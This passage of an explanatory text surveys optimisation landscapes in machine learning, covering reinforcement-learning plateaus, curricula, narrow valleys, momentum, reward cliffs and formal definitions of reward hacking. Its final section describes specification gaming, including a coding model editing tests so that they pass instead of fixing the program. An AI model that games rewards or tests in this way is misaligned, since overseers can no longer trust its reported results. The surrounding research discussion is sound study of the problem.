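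Solving the equations numerically shows how much this can slow learning. If the policy starts with J₁ = 0.02 and J₂ = 0.10, J₂ reaches 0.9 after about 14 units of time, but by then J₁ has dropped below 0.003. J₁ keeps falling to about 0.0004 and does not reach 0.5 until roughly 2,700 units have passed. A policy with the same initial total, but with J₁ and J₂ both at 0.06, reaches 0.5 on both after 21 units.

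Supervised training on the same problem has the same interference, with a cosine of −1/2. But supervised training maximizes ln J₁ + ln J₂, so each gradient has the factor 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), as in the one-parameter policy. This removes the saddle points, and learning stops only at the optimum. From the uneven start of 0.02 and 0.10, both success rates pass one half in about four units of time.

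Schaul and colleagues also ran simulations with sampled attempts, starting from a low total success rate. They measured the lowest learning speed in each run, ignoring the slow stretches near the start and the optimum. In 20 per cent of the runs that learned from their own attempts, this speed was 0.00001 or less. Even a plateau with a speed of about 0.0001 made learning ten times slower than on a balanced path.

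The very flat plateaus disappeared when each context had its own parameters, which removes interference between contexts. They also disappeared when the policy learned from uniformly random actions or from the right answers, so that its training data no longer depended on its own success. Severe plateaus in this problem therefore need both the interference and this dependence. With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned several contexts together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

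It is less clear how often this happens in larger systems. Schaul and colleagues suspected that it explains some plateaus in Atari games, which require several skills that may interfere with each other, but they didn't test this. They also pointed out that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no plateaus. A two-action policy that starts at random would normally succeed half the time, so the low starting success rates here are artificial, though they are realistic for tasks with many possible actions.

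### Gaps between easy and hard tasks

Tasks that share parameters can also help each other. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied when practice on short tasks gets a model past the plateau on longer ones. In their theoretical task, the prompt contains a starting state and L operations, and the model must apply them in order. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. A frozen part of the network can already apply a single operation almost perfectly, so training only has to teach the attention layer to pick the right operation at each step.

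Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on a task of L steps is close to Δ^L, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

At Δ = 0.5, Δ^L is about 3 per cent for five steps and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for forty-five. At Δ = 0.99, it is 95 per cent and 64 per cent. A model that is mediocre at each step thus gets a usable signal from short tasks and none from long ones. (In the network itself, Δ is also lower for long tasks, because attention has more operations to choose from.)

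If the training set mixes short and long tasks, the short ones train the attention that the long ones need. But their signal contains the factor 1 − Δ, so it fades as the model masters them. If the next tasks are only somewhat longer, they start to give a signal before the signal from the short ones fades, but if they are much longer, training has to continue on the faint signal from the nearly solved tasks.

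The theorem puts lengths on these plateaus. Suppose each task length in the mixture is R times the previous one, and let a plateau last from 99 per cent success on one length to 1 per cent success on the next. Let d be the number of possible states, L_max the longest task, η the learning rate, and c a constant that depends on the frozen part of the network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the plateau lasts

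- about (L_max/η) · d^(c − 1) updates if R grows without limit as d grows,
- at most about (L_max/η) · d^(cR/(c + R) − 1) updates if R is a fixed number of at least 2.

The exponent of d drops from 9 to about 0.7 when c = 10 and R = 2, for example. Success climbs to 99 per cent comparatively quickly after either kind of plateau. Both results hold in the limit of very large d, so they don't show how large a gap a particular model can cross. Huang and colleagues also proved that supervised training on every intermediate state escapes the flat region without short tasks, for task lengths up to a limit that grows slowly with d.

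They then trained two language models with GRPO to multiply numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems. When it trained only on five-digit problems, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates.

Mixtures of problem lengths behaved largely as the theory predicts. When the lengths were closely spaced, such as every length from three to nine digits, each length began to improve soon after the one before it, and the hardest reached a non-trivial accuracy. When they were widely spaced, such as three, six and nine digits, the next length had a long plateau and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. The experiments therefore confirm the plateaus better than the later jump, which never occurred for the hardest tasks in the widely spaced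 mixtures. Multiplication also suits the theory unusually well, since a longer problem needs more of the same steps. A hard proof, by contrast, may need an idea that no easier problem in the training set would teach.

### Prompts that jump from unsolved to solved

In ordinary training sets, difficulty doesn't rise in neat steps, and a model can fail on a prompt for a long time and then suddenly answer it correctly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what precedes such a jump in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, for ten updates on the same 1,024 prompts, with eight attempts per prompt in each update. They repeated the training with different random samples from the point where jumps were most frequent. They counted a prompt as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right.

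Failed attempts on prompts that the model later solved had higher entropy near the start of the answer than failed attempts on prompts that stayed unsolved. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On the prompts it later solved, the model still gave substantial probability to several ways of beginning, whereas on the others it quickly concentrated probability on one that failed.

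Chance would produce some of the jumps between unsolved and solved even if the model were not changing. A prompt with a constant 1 per cent success rate has a 47 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts, so it would often switch between the two. In one set of repeated runs, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went the other way. In the other set, the averages were about 118 and 103. Some jumps probably reflect learning, but these counts alone aren't enough to tell how many.

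Zhu and colleagues modified GRPO to use the entropy signal. When all attempts on a prompt fail, their method gives each one a penalty between 0 and 1, with larger penalties for attempts whose uncertainty is concentrated near the start, on the idea that the model can still change course easily there. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts rose from 70 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 80 per cent. On AIME2025, which also has 30 problems, it rose from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent. These gains amount to three and two problems, and the comparison does not include repeated training runs. Results on a Llama model were mixed, with a decline on AIME2025.

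To get a model off a plateau, an update must point towards better answers as well as be nonzero. In a control experiment, giving every failed attempt the same small penalty also produced an update where GRPO has none, but it worked much worse than the graded penalties. On AIME24 it ended 17.5 percentage points behind them at 256 attempts, which probably puts it below ordinary GRPO too. Pushing a model away from its failures moves probability to other answers, but most of those may also be wrong.

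### Is the limit in the model or in the signal?

When a reward curve stays at zero, people may conclude that the task is too hard for the model. "Too hard" could mean that no setting of the model's parameters solves the task, that the current policy practically never produces a solution, or only that it produces solutions too rarely for the training procedure to use them.

In the controlled classification tasks of Razin and colleagues, the same network that stalled under reinforcement learning learned the right labels when it was shown them. This proves that the network can represent the solution. But the labels gave it information that the reward didn't, so the result leaves open whether the network could have found the solution without them.

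The multiplication runs are better evidence on that point because they added no worked answers. The small model made no progress on five-digit problems alone. Longer problems became learnable in mixtures of closely spaced lengths with the same all-or-nothing reward, so easier problems were enough to supply the missing signal.

The model still matters because it determines how often the first successes occur. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, learned five-digit and six-digit multiplication without easier problems. This model differs from the smaller one in both size and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

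The results of Zhu and colleagues allow a more direct check for competition mathematics. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved before and after GRPO training, in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. Math-Beyond is a benchmark of problems meant to be too hard for base models.

| Benchmark | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, 256 attempts |
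|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 28.5% | 73.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| AIME24 | 8.6% | 28.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| AIME2025 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Math-Beyond | 4.3% | 13.4% | 39.8% | 33.7% |

Training greatly improved the model's first answer, but with 256 attempts the untrained model did slightly better on three of the four benchmarks. The differences on AMC23 and AIME24 are probably one problem each. GRPO seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The model therefore failed many problems at first because its success rate was low, not because it was completely unable to solve them.

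Many other problems stayed unsolved after 256 attempts, including about 60 per cent of Math-Beyond for the untrained model. The model may still be able to solve them. A problem with a success rate of 1 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of producing no right answer in 256 attempts, and at 0.1 per cent the chance is 77 per cent. At the lower rate, fewer than one in a hundred GRPO groups of eight would contain a success, so training would look just as flat as on a problem the model could never solve.

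## Narrow valleys and ridges

Progress can be slow in a narrow valley even when the gradient is large, because the gradient points mostly across the valley rather than along it. On a plateau, by contrast, the gradient is too small to guide training.

### A valley with two curvatures

Consider a loss with two parameters and its lowest point at x = y = 0:

f = (100x² + y²) / 2

The slopes are 100x and y, so a gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. At η = 0.019, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps back and forth across the valley and shrinks a thousandfold in 66 steps. Each step multiplies y by 0.981, so shrinking y as much takes 360 steps. A higher learning rate would shrink y faster, but above 0.02 the jumps in x grow. At 0.021, x is nearly 14,000 times its starting value after 100 steps.

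The numbers 100 and 1 are curvatures, which measure how quickly the slope changes along each direction. For a network with many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, here 100, is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, so here η must be below 0.02.

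The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, here 100. Even with the best single learning rate for this valley, 2/101, shrinking both parameters a thousandfold takes about 345 steps. For narrow valleys, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number. In a round bowl, where the condition number is 1, one step of the right length reaches the bottom. Neural networks usually have many curvatures close to zero and some negative ones, so the ratio isn't meaningful and researchers mostly report sharpness.

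Giving y its own, higher learning rate would solve this example, but only because the valley runs along an axis. The throwing machine's ridge ran diagonally, so separate learning rates for angle and speed would not have solved the problem there.

### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. For parameters w, each step computes

m ← βm + (1 − β)∇f(w), then w ← w − ηm

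where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. Across the valley, successive gradients have opposite signs and largely cancel. Along the floor they agree, so the average keeps them.

Momentum allows a higher learning rate because the cancellation damps the jumps. On a quadratic loss, the limit rises by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9. In the example above, with β = 0.67 and η = 0.1, both parameters shrink a thousandfold in fewer than 60 steps, compared with 345 without momentum. With well-chosen settings, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the condition number. At a condition number of 10,000, momentum reduces the number of steps from about 34,500 to about 700.

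### The edge of stability

Unlike the sharpness of a quadratic loss, which is constant, a network's sharpness changes as it trains. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks trained on the whole dataset at every step. It tended to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. On a quadratic, training diverges if the sharpness is above 2/η. The networks' loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

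The two-weight network, whose output is abx, shows one way in which oscillation can limit itself. Let the target s be 1. Every pair of weights with ab = 1 solves the task, so the valley floor is a curve. The sharpness on the floor is a² + b², which is lowest when the weights are equal and rises as they become unequal. Write e for the error 1 − ab. Multiplying out one gradient step gives

new (a² − b²) = (a² − b²)(1 − η²e²)

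A moderate error of either sign therefore makes the weights more equal, which moves them towards a flatter part of the valley. Suppose η is 0.2, so the limit on sharpness is 10, and training starts at a = 3.5 and b = 0.283. The error is only 0.01, but the sharpness is 12.3, so the error changes sign at every step and grows to almost 1.9 by the fifteenth. By then the weights are much closer in value, and after twenty steps the error is below 0.1. Training settles at a sharpness of about 6.9.

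In larger networks the sharpness often starts to rise again after such an episode, which would explain the hovering. The two-weight network does not show why the sharpness rises in the first place.

Later work by Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, models the smooth path through the middle of the oscillations. The oscillations average to zero but their squares do not, so where the sharpness varies, the oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. If the sharpness stays near 2/η, this push must cancel the part of the motion that would increase the sharpness. Movement in other directions continues, so the loss can still fall.

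When training uses small random batches of data, gradient noise also matters, and the stability limit depends on the batch size.

### River valleys in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. One common schedule briefly raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. While the rate is constant, the loss stays above that of a run whose rate declines gradually. When the rate drops, the loss falls steeply and often ends up below that of the gradual run.

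In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explained this with a landscape they call a river valley. Steep hillsides surround a floor that slopes gently downwards, and the river is the path along the floor where the gradient points in the flattest direction. The loss has two parts, the height of the river and the height of the parameters above it. A large step size moves the parameters quickly along the river but also pushes them higher up the hillsides.

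Suppose the loss along the river falls by 0.1 per unit of distance, a step at learning rate η covers η units, and oscillation adds 100η to the loss. Two runs start on the river at a loss of 3 and take 1,000 steps. At η = 0.01, the first run reaches a point where the loss on the river is 2.0, and oscillation raises its loss to 3.0. At η = 0.001, the second run reaches a point where the loss on the river is 2.9, and oscillation also raises its loss to 3.0. The two losses are equal, although the first run has travelled ten times as far. Lowering the first run's learning rate to 0.001 brings its loss down to about 2.1 once the oscillation has settled.

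Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, used a toy model to work out the cost of the oscillation. Its loss is

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + a(y)x² / 2

where c(y) is the height of the river at position y, x is the distance from it and a(y) is the curvature of the hillsides. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds a random kick of typical size ησ, where σ is the noise in the gradient. The shrinking and the kicks balance when the average of x² is ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)). The average excess loss is a/2 times that, or about ησ²/4 when ηa is small. The curvature has cancelled out, because steeper hillsides keep x closer to the river. As ηa approaches 2, the average of x² grows without limit, which is the edge of stability again.

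Wen and colleagues proved that when there are many steep directions at once, the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, with a constant of 1/2 instead of 1/4. They also proved that the distance travelled is close to the sum of the step sizes. Their proof for noisy gradients assumes a single straight river and noise only across it, so it doesn't establish that a real language model behaves this way.

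Liu and colleagues tested the proportionality on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 for 7,000 steps, then lowered it over 1,000 steps to a final value η_min, which they varied. For the larger final values, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η_min. The lowest loss came at a final value of about 0.00005 rather than zero, because with smaller values the learning rate dropped too fast for the parameters to settle into the valley.

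From the slope of 110, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4 per cent of the total, are steep and the rest are flat. This figure is rougher than the straight-line fit because it depends on an estimate of the gradient noise and on a formula for a simpler optimiser than the one they used, Adam.

### Evidence for the river

To look at the valley more directly, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and saved its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as expected if the two points lay on opposite hillsides. In a second run, they lowered the learning rate from 20 billion tokens onwards, and the loss fell smoothly along the line between that run's two endpoints.

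In a noisy bowl without any river, the loss would also dip between two points and drop when the learning rate fell. Better evidence for a river comes from lowering the rate at different times during a constant stage and comparing the resulting losses. In models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues lowered the learning rate shortly before 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, raising it again after the first two. The final losses were within 0.006 of those from separate runs with a gradually declining rate tuned to each length. Training at the high rate had therefore continued to make useful progress, although much of it did not show in the loss until the rate came down.

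This gives a partial test for a stalled run with a level loss curve. An engineer can copy the model at two points on the level stretch and lower the learning rate in each copy. If the later copy ends with a clearly lower loss, the parameters were moving along a valley. The timing matters, because when Wen and colleagues began lowering the rate just after a spike in the loss, the final loss was typically higher by 0.01 or more.

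Wen and colleagues also proposed a cause for the valley. Some next tokens are almost certain, such as the end of a well-known fact, whereas others could be any of many words. Their toy language pairs each city with a distribution of residents' names, and the model has one adjustable score for every combination of city and name. At the best setting of the scores, the curvatures belonging to one city add up to

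1 − (sum of the squared name probabilities)

If 99 per cent of residents share one name and the rest share another, the total is about 0.02. With ten equally common names it is 0.9, about 45 times as much. Uncertain tokens therefore produce steep directions, while predictable ones produce flat directions.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities. Lowering the learning rate helped more with cities whose names were less predictable (rank correlation 0.388). On the most predictable cities, lowering the rate gave slightly worse results than keeping it constant. The correlation is moderate, and the sentences are far simpler than ordinary text, so other features of language could also shape the valley.

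### Momentum in a winding valley

The factor (1 + β)/(1 − β) comes from quadratic losses, whose valleys are straight. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (September 2026) proved that it also applies to a river valley that bends, provided the river is very flat and turns slowly. They found that momentum hardly changes the speed along such a river at a given learning rate. It helps mainly by making higher learning rates stable.

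They illustrated this with the loss 2(x₂ − sin x₁)² − 0.1x₁, whose river follows a sine wave. At η = 0.4, plain gradient descent bounced across the valley without sustained progress, while momentum with β = 0.9 followed the river. With β = 0.999, training failed at every learning rate they tried, probably because such a long average of past gradients keeps pointing in the old direction after the river has turned.

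A small language model behaved similarly. Lu and colleagues trained a network of about 20 million parameters on simple children's stories, using stochastic gradient descent with different amounts of momentum. The table gives the final validation losses.

| Learning rate | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.066 | 2.065 | 2.073 |
| 1 | diverged | 1.781 | 1.783 |

Momentum made almost no difference at the lower learning rate but made training possible at the higher one. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to the highest stable learning rates implies that β = 0.9 raises the limit about four and a half times, well below the ideal factor of nineteen. They attribute the gap to bends in the river, its curvature and noise in the gradients. With Adam, the highest stable rate also rose with momentum, but it fell again as the momentum setting approached 1.

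### Cliffs in reward landscapes

When training maximises a reward, the valley becomes a ridge, and a step that is too long takes the policy off it. Recovery can be hard, because a policy that now fails most of its attempts may be on a plateau.

Researchers had long blamed noisy gradient estimates for much of the instability of policy-gradient training. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argued that the shape of the objective would make training hard even with perfect gradients, and that this shape differs greatly between tasks.

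Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped the reward landscape for 27 standard tasks, including balancing a pole, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. For each task they trained a policy with PPO, chose two random directions in parameter space, and measured the average total reward, or return, on a grid of points around the policy. A typical grid had 31 by 31 points, with 200,000 steps of play at each. Easy control tasks had wide peaks that often filled the plot. Games with rare rewards had flat regions broken by noisy spikes. They repeated four of the tasks with 18 separately trained policies each, and the plots for each task looked much the same.

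Random directions are almost always perpendicular to the direction in which training moves, so Sullivan and colleagues also measured returns along the policy gradient, using a million steps of play to estimate the gradient accurately. In almost every task, they found points in training where the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then collapsed. They counted a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 in parameter space, and by at least a quarter of the full range of returns seen along the measured lines.

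One experiment tested whether cliffs affect training. It gave 12 policies facing a cliff and 12 others a few updates each with either PPO or A2C, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't limit how far an update can change the policy. This was repeated for eight combinations of learning rate and batch length. At the cliffs, A2C lowered the average return in all eight, by between 0.3 and 8.5 per cent. Elsewhere it raised the average return in seven of the eight. PPO never changed the average return by more than 0.4 per cent, at cliffs or elsewhere.

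The cliffs are therefore more than an effect of the plotting method. The comparison is less informative about PPO, which might have avoided the cliffs only because it hardly changed performance in these tests. Sullivan and colleagues chose some settings to ensure that training reached the cliffs, and they left open how often this happens with well-tuned settings. They also could not tell which component of PPO protected it.

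### Why a small change can ruin a policy

Each action a robot's policy takes affects the situation in which it chooses the next one, so a slightly different push at the start can put a foot in a different place and change every later push. Ending an attempt when the robot falls makes the effect more abrupt. If a walking robot earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, a policy that barely keeps its balance at step 200 can earn 1,000 points, while an almost identical policy that falls there earns 200. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) examined this problem by changing a single weight in a trained policy for a simulated humanoid, and noted that stopping after a fall adds discontinuities to the landscape.

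Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, analysed how jagged such a landscape can become. They considered tasks that never end, in which a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the importance of each successive step. In a chaotic system, two paths that start a tiny distance δ apart separate roughly as δe^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how chaotic the system is. The paths become completely different after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The discounted weight of everything after that point is proportional to

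δ^(−ln γ / λ)

If λ is greater than −ln γ, this exponent is below 1, and the objective can change far more than the starting point does. Wang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for changes in the policy's parameters. Where the objective does vary this much, the landscape has no slope, because zooming in reveals more jaggedness instead of a straight line.

The simplest chaotic example from Wang and colleagues has a state s that changes to θs(1 − s) at each step, where θ is the policy's only parameter. At θ = 3.9, λ is about 0.5, and changing θ by a ten-millionth produces a completely different path after about 32 steps. Later steps carry less than a thousandth of the total weight when γ = 0.8, but 72 per cent when γ = 0.99, so at the higher value a change in the seventh decimal place of θ can noticeably alter the objective. In their plots, the landscape became rougher as γ increased.

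Their theorem limits how jagged the landscape can be, but it doesn't prove that every chaotic task reaches that limit. If every action received the same score, the landscape would be flat however chaotic the system was. They therefore also measured roughness directly, by sampling policies around a chosen point and checking how fast the variance of their scores shrank as the samples came closer together. On a smooth landscape, the variance shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance. For a simple pendulum, the measured power was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, they estimated a smoothness exponent of 0.43, compared with 1 for a smooth landscape. The landscape for a one-legged hopping robot was also jagged, except at a low discount factor.

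These measurements support the theory on a few tasks, but they were made around randomly chosen policies, not trained ones. The calculations also stopped after 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a task with smooth dynamics and a fixed end has a gradient everywhere. However, that gradient might describe a neighbourhood too small for any practical step.

Wang and colleagues also switched off the policy's randomness when they plotted the landscape. Ordinary policy-gradient training keeps the randomness, which averages over nearby actions and smooths the jagged parts, as it turned the throwing machine's cliff into a slope. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) analysed the drawback of this smoothing. More randomness makes the objective easier to optimise but moves it further from the original problem, so a policy that scores well on average with noisy actions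 may not be the best one without noise.

### Measuring how brittle a policy is

Two policies can have the same average return after an update but different risks of collapse. For example, one policy might always earn 2,700 points, while another earns 3,000 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that popular methods for controlling simulated robots pass through regions of parameter space where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. They also found simple paths from these regions to more stable policies, which suggests that the noisy regions are not everywhere.

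A follow-up, *Moments Matter* (2026), starts from the same measurement, which involves drawing many random batches of experience, using each to update the same starting policy once, separately, and recording the resulting returns. Keeping the spread of those returns narrow can make training more stable. But *Moments Matter* points out that estimating the spread directly takes a lot of computation, since every trial update needs its own evaluation.

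The training method also affects how much a policy's weights can change before it fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (October 2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which estimate how to improve a policy by testing many randomly altered copies. It measured how far the weights of a successful policy could change before half of 64 altered copies failed the task. Across simple control and maze tasks, policies from evolution strategies typically tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much change as those from PPO, depending on the definition of failure. This fits how evolution strategies work, because a policy gets a low score during training if its altered copies fail. The comparison covered only policies that had solved their tasks, which excluded 27 per cent of the PPO policies from the last five tasks.

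A narrow peak can thus come from the method as well as the task. Narrowness may not help to identify exploits, since a policy that does exactly what its designers intended can also be brittle.

### How far to trust the pictures

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) seems to contradict much of this. Its plots for several simulated robots show almost round peaks around trained policies, without the narrow shapes that appear when an optimiser plans a sequence of movements directly. But two-dimensional plots of very large systems tend to look round and gentle whatever the full landscape is like.

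If a network has a billion parameters, and a million directions have a curvature of 100 while the rest have a curvature of 0.001, the curvature along a random direction is close to the average, about 0.1. Any two random directions have nearly the same curvature, so a plot of the loss along them looks like a shallow round bowl. The plot doesn't show that the condition number is 100,000 or that gradient descent diverges at step sizes above 0.02. It is also unlikely to show the way along the valley, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular path. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00003.

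Plots along the gradient have the opposite bias, because the gradient is largest where the landscape is steep. They help find cliffs that training might reach, but they exaggerate how common cliffs are in the landscape as a whole.

How steep a surface looks also depends on the scale of the axes. Sullivan and colleagues point out that zooming in can make any continuous cliff look gentle, and zooming out can make any slope look like a cliff. Even a fixed distance in parameter space can be misleading. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, so the policy is the same, but a change of 0.01 to a single weight then has a different effect. Plots along random directions usually correct for this by scaling the directions to the size of the weights, but Sullivan and colleagues found no equally well-tested correction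 for plots along the gradient.

The networks studied were also small. Wang and colleagues plotted networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 64 units, and Wen and colleagues probed a language model with 124 million parameters. The landscape around a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may have a different shape.

Pictures are more convincing when they lead to testable predictions about training. The cliffs implied that A2C would lose reward at certain points, and it did. The river valley implied that lowering the learning rate would reveal progress, and it did so in models about ten times larger than the one plotted. Without such a test, a picture can show a cliff along the plotted line but can't rule out cliffs in other directions.

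## What it means to exploit an objective

Researchers have proposed several definitions of exploiting an objective, that is, raising its value without doing the task. Some well-known examples meet only some of these definitions.

### Five cases

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a team trained a policy on the score, which they expected to reflect the goal of finishing the race. The policy instead drove the boat in a large circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

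Two more cases come from digital evolution, which copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. In another, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's version passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

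A coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can exploit that objective by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. The ImpossibleBench benchmark makes this kind of cheating easy to count. Its tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026).

The last case is a harmless error, useful for checking that a definition doesn't catch too much. Suppose a proxy gives every answer its true reward plus 10. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy like this ranks answers exactly as the true reward does. The size of the gap between proxy and true reward is therefore a poor measure of exploitation. (The constant has to apply once per attempt. Ten extra points for every second of a race would favour slow boats.)

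### Easy solutions that defeat the purpose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) informally defines reward hacking as a case where the objective the designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The boat, the falling creatures, the empty list and the edited tests fit this definition, but the added constant doesn't. "Maximises" is too strong, though, because nobody showed that circling the lagoon gives the highest possible score.

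Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The second failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have general causes, such as imperfect sensors and the bugs that come with complicated systems, and are not just mistakes by individual designers.

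"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats negative side effects as a separate problem from reward hacking. A robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box as instructed has done its task, but its objective didn't include the vase.

The informal definition is weak because it depends on what the designer had in mind. Someone who only wanted fast creatures might be content with Sims's results. The definition also gives no way to tell in advance whether a proxy is safe to optimise.

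### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced intent with a second reward function. Let P(π) be the average total proxy reward of a policy π, and T(π) its average total true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

A pair of rewards, one a proxy and the other the true reward, is hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may therefore give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, as long as it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

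Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each clean room is worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though their true reward is twice as high.

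The safe proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a lower average proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher average true reward, 1.9.

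Skalse and colleagues proved that this almost always happens. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A proxy that is always zero is therefore unhackable, but it is useless for choosing between policies.

The proof uses the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. In a single decision with three possible actions, a policy is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Policies with equal true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. If the two sets cross at an angle, then from any point inside the triangle some direction raises the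 proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the two sets are parallel, the rewards either rise in the same direction and rank all policies identically, or rise in opposite directions and are hackable.

In a larger task, the triangle becomes a many-dimensional region and the lines become flat surfaces called hyperplanes. Skalse and colleagues showed that policies which give every action some probability fill a solid part of that region, so each can change slightly in any direction. The hyperplanes of the two rewards must coincide there, because otherwise some small change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other. Linearity then extends the result to all other policies.

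The argument needs only a small solid region, so the result still holds under many natural restrictions, such as considering only policies whose reward is within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, because the list consists of separate points. For any true reward and any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable and yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. To find one, we can gradually turn the true reward into its opposite. At the first change in the ranking, two policies tie, and no pair has yet swapped places. All-or-nothing room choices form a finite list, and so do ten saved versions of a model from which an engineer picks one. But the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the attic-only proxy is hackable even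 with all-or-nothing choices.

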